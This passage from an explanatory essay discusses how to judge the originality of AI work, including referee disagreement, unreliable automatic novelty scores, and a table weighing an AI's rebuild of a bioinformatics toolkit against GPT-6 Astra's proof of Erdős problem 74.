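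The October round again used anonymous solutions and thirty reviewers. They judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Poor citations make novelty harder to grade, because a borrowed idea without a reference looks like an original one. First Proof also found that AI systems still explain their proofs poorly, so an experienced referee may often be able to tell from the style that an AI wrote a solution.

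Referees won't always agree about what is new. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, showed graduate students pairs of examples and asked which was more creative. Their choices matched the existing human labels 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so their agreement was

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46,$$

or a little less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. The students were judging stories, practical solutions and research papers, and weren't specialists in all of these. Experts who grade proofs in their own field may agree more, but the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance construction also differed over its originality. A report should therefore give each referee's grade and not only the average.

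Automatic scores don't work well enough to replace referees, though they would be cheaper. Lu and colleagues tested four of them, including one that measures how much of the wording already appears on the web. That score separated human stories from AI ones, but was 0.71 for both accepted and rejected papers at a machine learning conference. A language model acting as judge gave the accepted papers 2.84 on average and the rejected ones 2.85. When it judged the same example three times, its verdicts were consistent in only 40% of cases. Acceptance is a rough stand-in for novelty, even though the researchers matched the papers for soundness and presentation, but verdicts this inconsistent would be unreliable under a better standard too.

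*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models on eight tasks and found that novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with other measures. One reason may be that "novelty" means something different in each task. In the mathematics and coding tasks, a solution is novel if it differs from the reference solutions. A needlessly roundabout calculation would therefore count as novel, but a proof that uses one standard step in an unexpected place might not.

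### Questions for a claim of general intelligence

These methods suggest a few questions, which the table applies to two claims. One is that Claude Opus 4.7 has general intelligence because it rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. The other is that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence because it settled Erdős problem 74.

| Question | Rebuilding the toolkit | Settling problem 74 |
|---|---|---|
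| What confirms the result? | Tests that compare the output with the original's | A Lean proof of a statement chosen beforehand |
| Was a solution already available? | Yes, and the model had probably seen the code | None known in August 2026 |
| Would known methods have been enough? | Yes, they produced the original | Apparently not in routine use, though the argument is elementary |
| How often does the system succeed, and at what cost? | $251 for one version; the best versions missed one test in 2,001 | Six of six attempts, for $47 to $271 each |
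| What did people supply? | A working program to imitate and its documentation | The question, its formal statement and a library of papers |
| What happens on other tasks? | Every model failed MirrorCode's most complex programs | Astra solved only 4 of the other 67 conjectures |

The toolkit is good evidence that the model can do a lot of careful work. Rebuilding a private program of similar size that the model had never seen would be better evidence, but even that wouldn't require an idea nobody had had before.

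Problem 74 is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Each point gets a colour, and joined points must have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs in which every finite part needs only two colours after a few lines are deleted. The permitted number of deletions grows with the size of the part, but as slowly as you like. They suspected that some of these graphs would still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that if the permitted number of deletions grows slowly enough, three colours are always enough.

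The proof removes odd loops of increasing length until two colours suffice, then puts the lines back in stages and uses the third colour to repair conflicts. Bloom had chosen the problem in advance as one whose solution would probably contain important new ideas. The proof uses little technical machinery, and experts haven't finished studying it, so it is too early to say how original it is. But Astra found it alone, at modest cost, and the six successful attempts contain what appear to be three different arguments, which one lucky guess can't explain.

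This makes the mathematical claim much stronger evidence of new solutions than the software claim. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls the leading AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. That may well be true, but it covers only one kind of work.
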